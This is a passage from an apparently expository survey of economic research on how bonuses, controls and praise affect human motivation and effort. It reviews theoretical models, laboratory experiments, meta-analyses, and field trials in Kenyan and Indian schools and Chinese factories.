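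The first term is his satisfaction from helping, where a measures how much he cares about the cause. The second is the value he places on his earnings, be, where g measures how much money matters to him. C(e) measures the time and trouble the deed takes. So far, pay and motivation add together as before.

The last two terms represent his reputation. E(a | e, b) is observers' estimate of his altruism, given his effort and the bonus offered, and A is how much he cares about that estimate. E(g | e, b) is their estimate of his greed, which he wants to be low, and G is how much he cares about that. A and G are larger when more people can see what he does. The observer may also be his later self, who remembers what he did but not exactly why.

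A bonus reduces the credit an agent gets for his effort, because observers then learn only the sum a + gb, where a is his intrinsic motivation, g is his taste for money and b is the bonus. They can't tell how much of the sum is a. As the bonus grows, the credit falls faster when people differ more in their taste for money, because greed is then a more likely explanation for any unusual effort.

To put numbers on this, let C(e) = e²/2 and let a and g be independent and normally distributed. Write q for the variance of g divided by the variance of a. If nobody minds looking greedy, so that G = 0, average effort is

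average a + b × average g + A/(1 + qb²)

If the average a is 0.1, the average g is 1, A = 0.2 and q = 400, unpaid effort is again 0.3, but two thirds of it now comes from the wish for other people's regard.

| Bonus | Effort from altruism and pay | Effort from reputation | Average effort | Profit if success is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.088 |
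| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.072 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.062 |

A bonus has to reach about 0.19 before people work as hard as they did without pay. As the bonus rises, the people doing the work also change, because those who like money join and some who care about the cause drop out, as some of Upton's blood donors did.

Small payments do more to discourage effort if people mind looking greedy, even slightly. When people don't mind (G = 0), a bonus of 0.01 raises average effort by 0.002. When they mind slightly (G = 0.01), the same bonus lowers it by 0.036. Doing a lot of work is a sign of greed only if the work is profitable. Bénabou and Tirole point out that outside the laboratory, work becomes profitable only when the payment covers the value of the person's time, which may be a substantial sum.

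A charity might offer public praise instead of money. This also has limits if people differ in how much they care about their image, because observers begin to suspect that a well-publicised donor is after the publicity. In the model, once publicity is high, multiplying it by eight only doubles the extra giving it produces.

### What a contract reveals about other people

A principal's choice of contract may also show what she expects of people. Sliwka assumes three kinds of agent. Some are always selfish, some are always fair, and the rest are conformists, who behave fairly if they believe that always-fair agents outnumber always-selfish ones. The principal has learned from earlier employees how common fairness is, and she chooses whether to trust the agent, for instance with a fixed wage, or to control him with incentives or restrictions.

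Suppose a principal earns 10 from a fair agent she trusts and 11 from one she controls. A selfish agent earns her 6 if she controls him and nothing if she trusts him. If she knew the agent's type, she would always choose control. Now suppose 40% of agents are conformists and she has found 80% of the others to be fair. If conformists take a fixed wage as a sign of her optimism, trust makes them behave fairly and earns her 8.8 on average, against 8.4 for control. If she had found only 20% of the others to be fair, trust would earn her 5.2 and control 6.6. She gains from trust only if she is optimistic, so conformists are right to take a fixed wage as a sign that she is.

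This works only if conformists make up between 33% and 56% of agents. Even an optimist prefers control if there are fewer. If there are more, a pessimist would also offer a fixed wage to win them over, so conformists would stop taking the wage as a sign of optimism. Raising the fixed wage can restore that belief because it makes pretending to be an optimist more expensive. Sliwka's model can therefore explain why a generous salary might increase effort while a bonus that costs the same reduces it.

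Control can also improve the norm if conformists copy their colleagues rather than people in general. If strict rules drive away mainly selfish employees, those who stay may be fair enough that the conformists act fairly too.

Agents may also care what their own principal thinks of them. Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Paying Respect* (2007) gives the example of academics who keep working hard as they near retirement, with almost nothing financial to gain. Their *Pride and Prejudice* (2008) models the value of esteem as depending on who gives it. In this model, bonuses and controls damage morale because they lead the agent to conclude that the principal isn't worth impressing. By the same reasoning, the agent wants the good opinion of a principal who pays well unconditionally or plainly believes in the mission.

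Sliwka doubted that an earlier version of this theory could explain experiments in which the principal and agent are strangers who never meet. In such experiments, a belief about people in general can still affect behaviour, but it is less obvious why anyone would want the esteem of someone they will never know.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

All these theories allow pay to backfire, but they disagree about when. The table gives the predictions that follow from each mechanism acting alone.

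| Situation | News about the task or ability | Reputation | Social norm | Principal's esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that a coin toss set the bonus | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The agent already knows the task and his own ability | No harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Nobody else learns of the bonus | Harm | Harm only through self-image | Harm | Harm |
| The agent can see how others behave | Harm | Harm | Little or no harm | Harm |
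| The bonus ends and a new principal takes over | Harm lasts | Harm ends | Harm may last | Harm ends |

Deciding by coin toss whether to offer pay is perhaps the most useful test, because it keeps the payment for the task but removes anything the agent could infer from the principal's choice. Many experiments assign pay at random, but this isn't the same test unless the participants know the assignment is random.

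The timing of a fall in effort is harder to interpret. In the 2003 model, any bonus a principal would choose to offer raises effort while it lasts, but other bonuses can lower effort immediately. For example, if the owner offered the repairman 1 and he concluded that the machine was rusted, he would turn the job down. The owner has no reason to make such an offer, but an experimenter might, so an immediate fall in an experiment doesn't necessarily contradict the model.

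Some of the evidence for crowding out may not reflect a lasting loss of motivation. A student who has just spent an hour solving puzzles for money may stop because he is tired of them, or because unpaid puzzles don't seem worth doing right after paid ones. Either feeling could pass by the following week. To check, researchers would have to keep measuring his effort after the pay stops and compare it with his effort before the pay began. Even a full recovery wouldn't show that one of these feelings caused the drop, because someone whom a bonus had misled into thinking he would dislike a task could also recover his motivation by doing it and finding that he likes it.

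Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey of programmes to help people lose weight, stop smoking or wear seat belts. Participants offered rewards did better at first than those offered none, but worse in the long run. This long-run difference is hard to explain by short-term boredom.

Pay can also change what a person thinks the task is. The psychologists Condry and Chambers argued in 1978 that rewards turn attention from the activity to the product, and people paid to solve problems typically choose easier ones. A student paid per puzzle may reasonably decide that the experimenter wants many solutions. He likes puzzles as much as ever but learns less from the easy ones, much as a teacher paid for test scores neglects discussion. Bénabou and Tirole accept this explanation for some cases, but reply that it can't account for the health programmes, where participants had no easier version of the task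 to choose, or for people who say afterwards that the task interests them less. Where it applies, the principal may only need to explain what she wants or pay for harder puzzles. Neither would help if the student had stopped caring about puzzles.

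## Laboratory experiments

In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci (1971) paid students to solve puzzles and measured their interest by recording what they did when they thought nobody was watching, rather than relying on whether they said they liked the puzzles. The experiment had only 24 participants, but its measure of interest set the pattern for most later work.

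In three sessions on different days, the students assembled the pieces of a three-dimensional puzzle called Soma into given shapes. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, half the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told these students that the money had run out.

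Between the first and third sessions, the students who had been paid lost interest relative to those who never were. The difference was a little over a minute of the eight minutes and only marginally significant. The paid students had also just learned that they would no longer earn a dollar for the same work, so some of them may have been annoyed rather than bored.

Deci repeated the test at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers earned an extra 50 cents a headline for three weeks and a second team of four earned nothing extra. After the payments stopped, the second team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Because each condition had only one team, any other difference between the teams could explain this result. In a third experiment, with 24 students, he used praise instead of money. Students who were told they were doing well stayed interested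 in the puzzles, while the others became less interested.

In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) support the theory that grew out of these experiments, but they concede that the findings were shaky and that a leading journal would not publish them today. According to that theory, a reward reduces interest when it makes people feel controlled and increases it when it shows them they are good at something. The theory concerns what people do after the reward ends. Deci did not dispute that paying students a dollar a puzzle could make them work harder while they were earning it.

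### Better tests of the same idea

*Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973) reports an experiment on 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, when the pens were available again during ordinary play, the children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise.

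This experiment is much more informative than Deci's because it includes the surprise group. Those children received the same certificate and kept their interest, so the loss of interest came from promising the certificate rather than from giving it. The delay also makes it unlikely that the children were just tired of drawing.

Kou Murayama and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2010 with Japanese participants, who played a stopwatch game inside a brain scanner. As Ryan and colleagues describe it, half the players expected money for each success, and the other half unexpectedly received a comparable sum at the end. The players who expected money then played less in their free time. The parts of their brains that respond to reward were more active than the other group's while money was on offer, but less active in a second session without payment. The scans are consistent with a loss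 of interest after payment, but they can't show whether players felt controlled or were merely disappointed that the game was unpaid.

### Paying a little

Employers usually want to know how people work while a bonus is in force. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this directly in *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All* (1998; journal version 2000). They gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions like those in an intelligence test and paid each student 60 shekels for taking part. One group of 40 earned nothing more, and three other groups of 40 earned an extra sum for each correct answer. The smallest sum was a tenth of a shekel, about three US cents.

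| Pay per correct answer (shekels) | Average correct answers | Average bonus paid (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 102.3 |

Compared with no payment, the smallest payment cut the number of correct answers by almost a fifth, while one shekel per correct answer raised it by a little over a fifth. Tripling the one-shekel rate did not raise it further. A principal who paid one shekel per correct answer would have spent 34.7 shekels to get 6.3 more answers than she would have got without paying, or about 5.5 shekels for each additional answer. Paying no bonus was therefore best unless an additional answer was worth more than that to her.

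Several theories of crowding out predict this pattern, and the experiment does not show which is right. Each student knew only his own terms, and a student offered three cents might have concluded that the questions were unimportant or that the experimenter was stingy. The result also depends on the 60-shekel fee, since a student who has accepted it may feel that he owes a decent effort until he is offered money for each answer.

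In further experiments, Gneezy and Rustichini had people act as principals and choose the incentive. The vast majority wrongly assumed that more pay was always a better incentive. A real employer could make the same mistake, but would have a chance to learn from the results.

It is uncertain how often small payments backfire. One common piece of advice is to "pay enough or don't pay at all", which conflicts with another, to pay but not too much. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023), an experiment on members of the general public, addressed this conflict by testing whether crowding out is less likely among people who had little motivation to begin with. If it is, each rule would be right for different people. The experiment measured each person's motivation before, during and after payment, as such a test requires.

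A 2025 replication on paying citizens to help with public services found no penalty for small sums. The original experiments had found that money did not increase such help. FORRT's *Financial Rewards Do Not Stimulate Coproduction*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Modest payments made people more willing to help with commissioning services, but larger payments had no further effect. Payment had little effect on their willingness to help deliver the services. Unlike experiments in which participants answered 50 questions, the replication measured only stated willingness, which requires less effort.

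### Imposing a minimum

A principal can also show distrust by setting a floor on effort. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave each agent 120 points and let him decide how many to pass to a principal, who received double the amount he passed. The principal could require a minimum transfer or leave the amount up to him. Each agent said in advance what he would do in both cases. About 70 agents faced each level of the minimum.

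| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer if she left him free | Average transfer if she imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A selfish agent transfers nothing when left free and exactly the minimum when the principal imposes one, so under standard theory she should always impose it. But imposing a minimum of 5 halved the transfer she received. With a minimum of 20, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Most principals seem to have expected control to backfire, since about seven in ten left the agent free when the available minimum was 5 or 10.

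A minimum transfer raises what selfish agents give and may lower what generous agents give, so its effect on the average depends on the mix of agents. Suppose that half the agents would freely transfer 40 and half nothing. A minimum of 10 then gains the principal 10 from each selfish agent, and the principal loses overall only if the generous agents cut their transfers by more than 10 on average. A slightly larger share of selfish agents could reverse the result even if attitudes to control did not change.

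Replications suggest that some agents do give less when controlled. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated Falk and Kosfeld's treatments with the two lower minimums four times, on 476 people. They found the effect again, but principals usually lost less from these agents than they gained from the rest. Studies in different countries have since found different shares of agents who resent control. The resentment probably exists, but Falk and Kosfeld's first estimates of the resulting losses were probably too high.

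Agents seem to direct some of their resentment at the principal herself. Burdin, Halliday and Landini, in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, compared a minimum imposed by the principal with one imposed by a third party who had nothing to gain from it. Agents objected much less to the third party's minimum, which suggests that they were not reacting only to the loss of freedom. The result fits the idea that they were rewarding a principal for trusting them or punishing her for not doing so. Rules from a regulator or a distant head office may therefore do less harm than the same rules from an immediate boss.

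### Testing the contract models

Fehr and Schmidt (2004) studied the multitask problem in the laboratory in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, whereas the experiments discussed above were designed around motivation. The agent chose effort on two tasks, but the contract could cover only one of them. The principal could offer a binding piece rate for that task or announce a bonus that she could withhold after seeing what the agent had done.

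If everyone cares only about money, a promised bonus is worthless, because the principal will keep the money once the work is done and the agent, expecting this, will do as little as he can. A piece rate at least gets the measurable task done. Almost all agents on piece rates concentrated on that task and neglected the other, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. But many principals paid substantial bonuses to agents who had worked hard on both tasks. Agents expected these bonuses, and the bonus contracts did far better than the piece rates.

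Unlike the employers in Baker and colleagues' model, these principals had no lasting relationship with their agents to protect, so a sense of fairness must partly explain why they paid bonuses. It is unclear whether they would still pay if the bonus were a month's salary. The principals could also see how much effort their agents had made, while a real supervisor may see only part of it.

In related experiments, principals could pay a high wage up front and ask for high effort in return, relying on the agent's fairness. An agent who already has the money loses nothing by shirking, and enough agents shirked that these contracts did worse than enforceable incentives. With a bonus, the principal decides whether to pay after the agent chooses how hard to work, so even selfish agents have a reason to work if they expect her to be fair.

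Mission motivation is harder to study because people choose their employers. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, solved this by assigning the employer at random. Weeks beforehand, they surveyed students about which organisations they supported. The students then prepared letters for one of the two campaigns in the 2012 American presidential election, some for their own candidate and some for his opponent. Within each group, some students earned a flat payment and others earned more for each letter.

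Students who worked for their own side produced over 70% more than those who worked for the other side. Performance pay also raised output, but mostly among students working for the other side. An employer with mismatched workers could therefore use performance pay to recover some of the lost effort.

The second result only partly supports Besley and Ghatak's model, in which a given bonus adds the same amount of effort whatever the agent's motivation. The matched students responded less. Pay may have crowded out some of their enthusiasm, or they may already have been working about as fast as anybody can handle letters, and output alone does not distinguish the two explanations.

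The gap of over 70% also exaggerates what a typical employer could gain from better matching. Some of it must reflect workers' reluctance to help an opponent, and Carpenter and Gong describe matching as a strong motivator "especially compared to mismatches". Few charities employ people who oppose their mission. A comparison with neutral workers would be more relevant to a head teacher choosing between an enthusiastic applicant and an indifferent one.

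When an agent and a principal share a mission, the agent may work harder because his effort serves a cause he supports, or because the principal supports it too. *What drives motivated agents*, a later experiment, separated these two motives and found that agents cared mostly about whether the principal shared their mission. An agent who valued only results would have no reason to care about the principal's opinions. If this holds in real organisations, a charity's staff could work less hard when they stop believing that their director shares their mission, even if the charity's work has not changed.

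### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments in Deci's tradition and have argued for thirty years about what the results show. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies by putting them on one scale. The usual scale is d, the rewarded group's average score minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If d is −0.40 and scores are normally distributed, about 66% of unrewarded people score higher than the average rewarded person, compared with 50% if rewards made no difference.

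In a 1994 meta-analysis of about 100 studies, Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that rewards generally did little harm to intrinsic motivation. In their 1996 reply to critics, *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, they said that rewards did harm only when they were tangible, promised in advance, and given for simply doing a task, regardless of how well. They described these conditions as highly restricted and easy to avoid.

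In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the same literature.

| Reward given for | Effect on free-choice behaviour (d) | Effect on self-reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | Not significant |
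| Positive feedback (praise) | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Promised rewards reduced the time people spent on a task afterwards by much more than they reduced the interest people reported, so researchers who rely on questionnaires will see a smaller problem than those who observe behaviour. Both measures are imperfect, because people may say they enjoyed a task to be polite, and they may leave a puzzle alone because they are tired of it.

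The type of reward matters even more. Praise and money have effects of similar size in opposite directions, so an average over all rewards depends on how many studies of each kind it includes. With equal numbers of studies of praise and of pay for completion, the figures in the table would average almost exactly zero, which would not help anyone decide whether to pay a bonus.

The remaining disagreement is over dull tasks. Deci and his colleagues held that a reward cannot undermine interest that was never there, and they based their main results on interesting tasks. Cameron and Pierce had combined dull and interesting tasks. In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated them and found that rewards increased the time people chose to spend on uninteresting tasks. For interesting tasks, they too found harm from tangible rewards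 that were promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance.

By this point the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest, but they still disagreed about rewards for doing well. These matter most for contracts because they include performance bonuses. Deci and his colleagues found that such rewards reduced intrinsic motivation, while Cameron and colleagues found that rewards tied to the level of performance left interest unchanged or raised it. Such a reward puts pressure on people but also gives those who earn it evidence that they are competent, so its effect probably depends on whether most participants succeed. An experiment in which everyone earns the reward therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a sales contest with one prize.

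Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the 1999 analysis had met no significant challenge. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rival meta-analysis published in 2001, though they are right that the earlier rival one contained errors, which its critics documented. Readers have good reason to accept the findings on which both sides agree and to treat the effect of performance rewards on later interest as unsettled.

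In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) studied performance rather than interest after a reward. They combined 183 sets of results covering more than 200,000 people at school, at work and in laboratories. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better whether or not incentives were present, with estimated correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. The correlation was weaker where incentives depended directly on performance, perhaps because everybody then had a reason to work.

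They also found that incentives better predicted the quantity of people's work, while intrinsic motivation better predicted its quality. This fits the multitask model, since quantity is usually easier to measure. But most of the evidence on motivation is correlational, and people tend to enjoy what they are good at, so the finding does not establish that making workers more interested would improve their work, or that a bonus for quantity would reduce quality.

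More recently, researchers have moved away from asking whether rewards are good or bad overall. In *The role of rewards in motivation*, a 2025 review of research on learning, Bardach and Murayama suggest that the effect of a reward may change as a person learns. A reward can get a student to start a subject he would otherwise avoid, and as he learns more, the learning may become rewarding in itself. An outside reward could then interrupt the process. This would explain why rewards help with dull tasks and harm interesting ones, since the same task can go from dull to interesting. Bardach and Murayama offer a framework for further experiments and do not calculate new effect sizes.

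### From an hour's task to a job

Pay specialists have long doubted that these experimental findings should worry employers. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: More Smoke Than Fire* (Gerhart and Ledford, 2013) reviews the evidence and shares this doubt. Deci's measure is usually of limited relevance to work because it records what people do in their free time after payment has ended for good, whereas an employer goes on paying and mostly cares about working hours. The measure is more relevant when a firm abolishes a bonus scheme, or when it hopes that staff will do useful things the scheme does not cover.

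Experimenters chose puzzles and felt-tip pens because people like them. Much paid work is closer to the dull tasks on which rewards did no harm, and many jobs combine dull and enjoyable tasks. The participants were mostly children and students, and in the 1999 meta-analysis tangible rewards tended to be more harmful for children than for college students. That trend may not continue into middle age, but it is a reason not to apply results from nursery schools to middle-aged workers.

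Payment also means something different at work. A student who volunteers for an experiment may not expect a dollar for solving a puzzle, so the offer changes what he thinks he is doing. An employee expects a salary from the start, and his employer decides whether to tie part of it to results. An experiment that compares some pay with no pay cannot measure the effect of that decision. Gneezy and Rustichini came closer to measuring it, because all their students received the same fee before any bonus.

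Random assignment gives these experiments their strength, but it also prevents participants from choosing whom to work for. In the models, a contract affects who applies and who leaves as well as how hard people work. A bonus that irritated half the staff might still be profitable if they left and people who liked it replaced them, but it might fail if those who left were the ones doing the unmeasured work. An experiment that assigns people to a contract for an hour can't show either of these effects.

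An hour-long session is also too short for people to learn how to game a measure, for a supervisor to gain or lose a reputation for fairness, or for people to come to expect a new bonus. The stakes are much lower than in a job. A student who resents being offered three cents an answer loses only 15 cents by giving up on five questions, while an employee who works less because of an insulting bonus may lose their job.

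## Field experiments

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different contract terms and follow them in their ordinary jobs for anything from a day to several years. To test the multitask model this way, they must also check the work that the contract doesn't reward.

### Prizes that filled the exam room

In western Kenya in the late 1990s, teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and their pay depended on experience and education rather than results. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a two-year programme there that gave teachers prizes for their pupils' exam scores. A Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered it to 50 schools that the researchers picked at random from a list of 100 struggling ones. Schools competed on their average score in the district exams, and teachers at the winning schools received a suit, tableware, a tea set or bed linen,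 worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. About half the schools won a prize.

To discourage teachers from raising the average by getting rid of weak pupils, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It gave those who missed the exam zero in English and 15 out of 100 in the other subjects, probably less than they would have got by guessing.

The table compares the prize schools with the other 50. Scores are in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile.

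| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Pupils taking the district exams (percentage points) | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| District exam scores | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Scores on a separate exam that earned no prize | +0.05 | −0.02 | |

Teachers clearly responded to the prizes, and more strongly after seeing the first awards ceremony. But about two thirds of the second-year rise in the formula score came from more pupils taking the exam. An absent pupil counted as about 13 points in the school's average across subjects, while a typical pupil who sat the exam counted as 38. Having seven more pupils in every hundred take the exam therefore raised the average by about 1.8 points, and higher marks among those who sat it added only about one point. Entry cost a family about two dollars, so teachers could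 win a prize such as a tea set more easily by persuading parents to pay than by teaching better.

The teachers did not come to school more often. Three quarters of those interviewed claimed to have set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Headmasters did report more exam-preparation sessions. On one English test, pupils in the prize schools improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer. This fits with coaching in exam technique, though the test had only four hard multiple-choice questions.

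No other outcome got measurably worse. Pupils were no more likely to drop out, and their scores on the unrewarded exam stayed about the same. The prizes therefore did not displace good teaching, which is a risk in the multitask model. The Kenyan results look more like Baker's model, in which the bonus induces effort that raises the measure more than it raises value.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. The programme's effects on the two exams did not differ significantly, and the unrewarded exam switched from multiple choice to mostly written answers in the second year, so the exams differed in format as well as in rewards. The formula score fell back once teachers no longer had a reason to get more pupils to sit the exam, but so many pupils had left the sample by then that Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out that pupils kept all their gains in exam scores, or that they lost them all.

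### Gains in subjects that earned no bonus

A larger trial in India, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011), had better results. It covered 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, each teacher's bonus depended on her own pupils' progress. In another 100, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the progress of the whole school. The last 100 had no bonuses.

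The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average scores in maths and language improved. In the first year, only improvement beyond five points counted. A teacher whose pupils gained ten points that year earned 2,500 rupees, when a typical salary was about 8,000 rupees a month. The researchers expected bonuses to average about 3% of annual pay.

The scheme was designed to be hard to game. Every pupil's progress counted, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on those close to a pass mark. Outside examiners ran the tests. In the second year, an absent pupil counted as having lost five points, the largest loss any pupil could count for, so keeping a weak pupil at home could never raise a bonus. Pupils in the bonus schools were just as likely to miss the tests as pupils elsewhere.

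After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses. They did better on both new questions and ones from earlier tests, and on both written and multiple-choice questions, so they had probably learned more rather than just practised for the test.

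The researchers also gave an extra teacher to each school in a second group of 100, and a cash grant for materials to each school in a third group of 100. Over the same two years, the schools in these two groups gained 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the bonus schools, even though the bonuses cost about a quarter less.

It is less clear what the teachers did differently. As in Kenya, they were absent as often as before. In interviews, teachers in the bonus schools were more likely to mention extra homework, extra classes and practice tests. The Kenyan teachers' claims about homework give reason to distrust such answers, but in India the pupils of teachers who reported these activities also tended to do better.

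Muralidharan (2011) followed the trial for five years in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*. After the third year, uncertain funding forced the project to shrink, and a lottery decided which half of the bonus schools would continue. Children who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses finished ahead of pupils in the comparison schools by 0.54 standard deviations in maths, 0.35 in language, 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies. These figures come from a single year group, and by the end more than half of the original pupils in the comparison schools were no longer taking the tests. The share was similar in the bonus schools, which makes a serious bias less likely.

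### One teacher's share of a school bonus

The whole-school bonuses worked about as well as individual bonuses in the first year, but after two years the gain was 0.15 standard deviations from school bonuses and 0.28 from individual ones. After five years, the gain from school bonuses was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

A typical school had three teachers. If their classes were equal in size, a teacher who raised her own pupils' average by three points would raise the school's average by one. She would earn 1,500 rupees under the individual bonus but only 500 under the school bonus, and each of her colleagues would also receive 500 for her work. Muralidharan was surprised that three people who saw each other every day could not hold one another to a higher standard. Free riding may not be the whole explanation, because he also found that school bonuses did no worse relative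 to individual ones in larger schools, where each teacher's share was smaller.

The two kinds of bonus also led to different kinds of learning. After the first year, pupils in schools with whole-school bonuses did better than the comparison group only on repeated questions, and their gains were mostly confined to multiple choice. Pupils whose teachers had individual bonuses improved on every kind of question. The Kenyan prizes, which also went to whole schools, had similarly narrow effects. To explain this, Glewwe and colleagues had suggested that a weak incentive may be enough to make teachers do easy things that raise scores, such as coaching, while only a stronger one gets them to teach better.

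If they are right, the usual advice to weaken a bonus when the measure is flawed could backfire. In the simplest version of Baker's model, a lower bonus rate reduces useful and useless effort in the same proportion. But if coaching is easier to start than good teaching, a low rate may lead teachers only to coach.

### Faster work and more defects

Unlike the two school trials, a trial in five Chinese factories found that a bonus damaged unrewarded work. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and satellite-navigation devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made them, so a careless worker ran almost no risk. For the experiment, hidden inspectors checked every item and traced it to the person responsible.

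After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one, in random order. The bonus paid workers for each unit above an hourly target set, on average, 24% higher than normal output. In one of the factories, the bonus added about 40% to the day's pay. On the day without a bonus, workers received a letter encouraging them to work hard.

The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and the bonus raised it by about 26%, so the bonus itself accounted for only about 16 points of the increase. A manager who compared output before and after introducing the bonus would also have credited it with the effect that a little attention could have achieved for free.

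Defects also rose, from an average rate of 0.9% in the baseline period to 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Comparing the same workers across conditions, Hong and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because the calculation used logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and a quarter of the hourly readings showed no defects. The researchers found the same pattern using the defect rate directly.

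A large percentage increase in faults may be worth accepting if faults are rare. Suppose each item can have only one fault and a worker makes 1,000 items with the letter, 12 of them faulty. With the bonus she would make 1,162, about 19 of them faulty. The firm would get 155 more good items and about seven more faulty ones. Before the cost of the bonus, it would gain unless a faulty item costs it more than about 23 times what it earns on a good one. A faulty wall clock is unlikely to cost that much, but a burglar alarm that fails in a customer's house might.

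Almost all of the effect came from factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their workers produced 29% more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate rose by 97%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. In the published version of the study (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), quality also fell significantly only among the flat-wage workers.

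Among the flat-wage workers, each 1% of extra output went with about 2.2% more defects. At that ratio, an output gain of 3.7% would mean roughly 8% more defects, which would be easy to miss in a study of this size. The results therefore do not show that piece-rate workers are more careful. In the model, the piece-rate workers had already traded quality for speed when their employers first put them on piece rates, long before the experiment. Other differences between the factories could also have contributed, since the factories chose their own pay systems. However, the researchers picked simple supporting jobs that workers were unlikely to have chosen for the form of pay.

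The bonus worked as well in the second half of the day as in the first, but the experiment can't show what would have happened after a month. By then, customers might have complained and managers might have started checking.

Whether anyone observes quality seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could see it. Hong and colleagues also cite a trial in which an economics journal paid its referees for prompt reports. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. A principal who cannot pay for quality may therefore still be able to protect it by checking it and letting people know she has.

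### Where the extra effort comes from

| Trial | Paid work | Unpaid work |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan schools, second year | Exam scores up 0.14 standard deviations | No clear change in separate exam |
| Indian schools, second year | Maths up 0.27, language up 0.17 | Science up 0.11, social studies up 0.18 |
| Chinese factories, flat wage | Output up 29% | Defect rate up 97% |
| Chinese factories, piece rate | Output up 3.7% | No significant change in defects |

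In the multitask model, the effect of a bonus on work it doesn't reward depends on how strongly the two tasks compete for the agent's effort (C12). A factory worker who folds instruction sheets twice as fast has to concentrate harder to fold them properly, so C12 is well above zero and a bonus for speed reduces care.

Lessons in different subjects also compete for a teacher's time, but only if she has none to spare. Surveys in India found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. Suppose a teacher spends three hours of a six-hour day in the staff room. If a bonus persuades her to teach an extra hour of maths, she can take the hour from her time in the staff room without cutting her science lessons. A colleague who already teaches all six hours would have to cut an hour of science. C12 is therefore close to zero for the first teacher and large for the second,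 even though they have the same job.

Spare time explains why science scores did not fall in India, but not why they rose. Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested whether teachers in the bonus schools had also put more effort into science and social studies, and found that their pupils did no better in those subjects than comparison pupils who had made the same progress in maths and language. The teachers had probably not changed their science lessons, but their pupils read better and so were more likely to understand and answer the questions. The subjects were therefore linked through how children learn, not through teachers' effort costs, and this link made the bonus more valuable without changing how teachers divided their effort.

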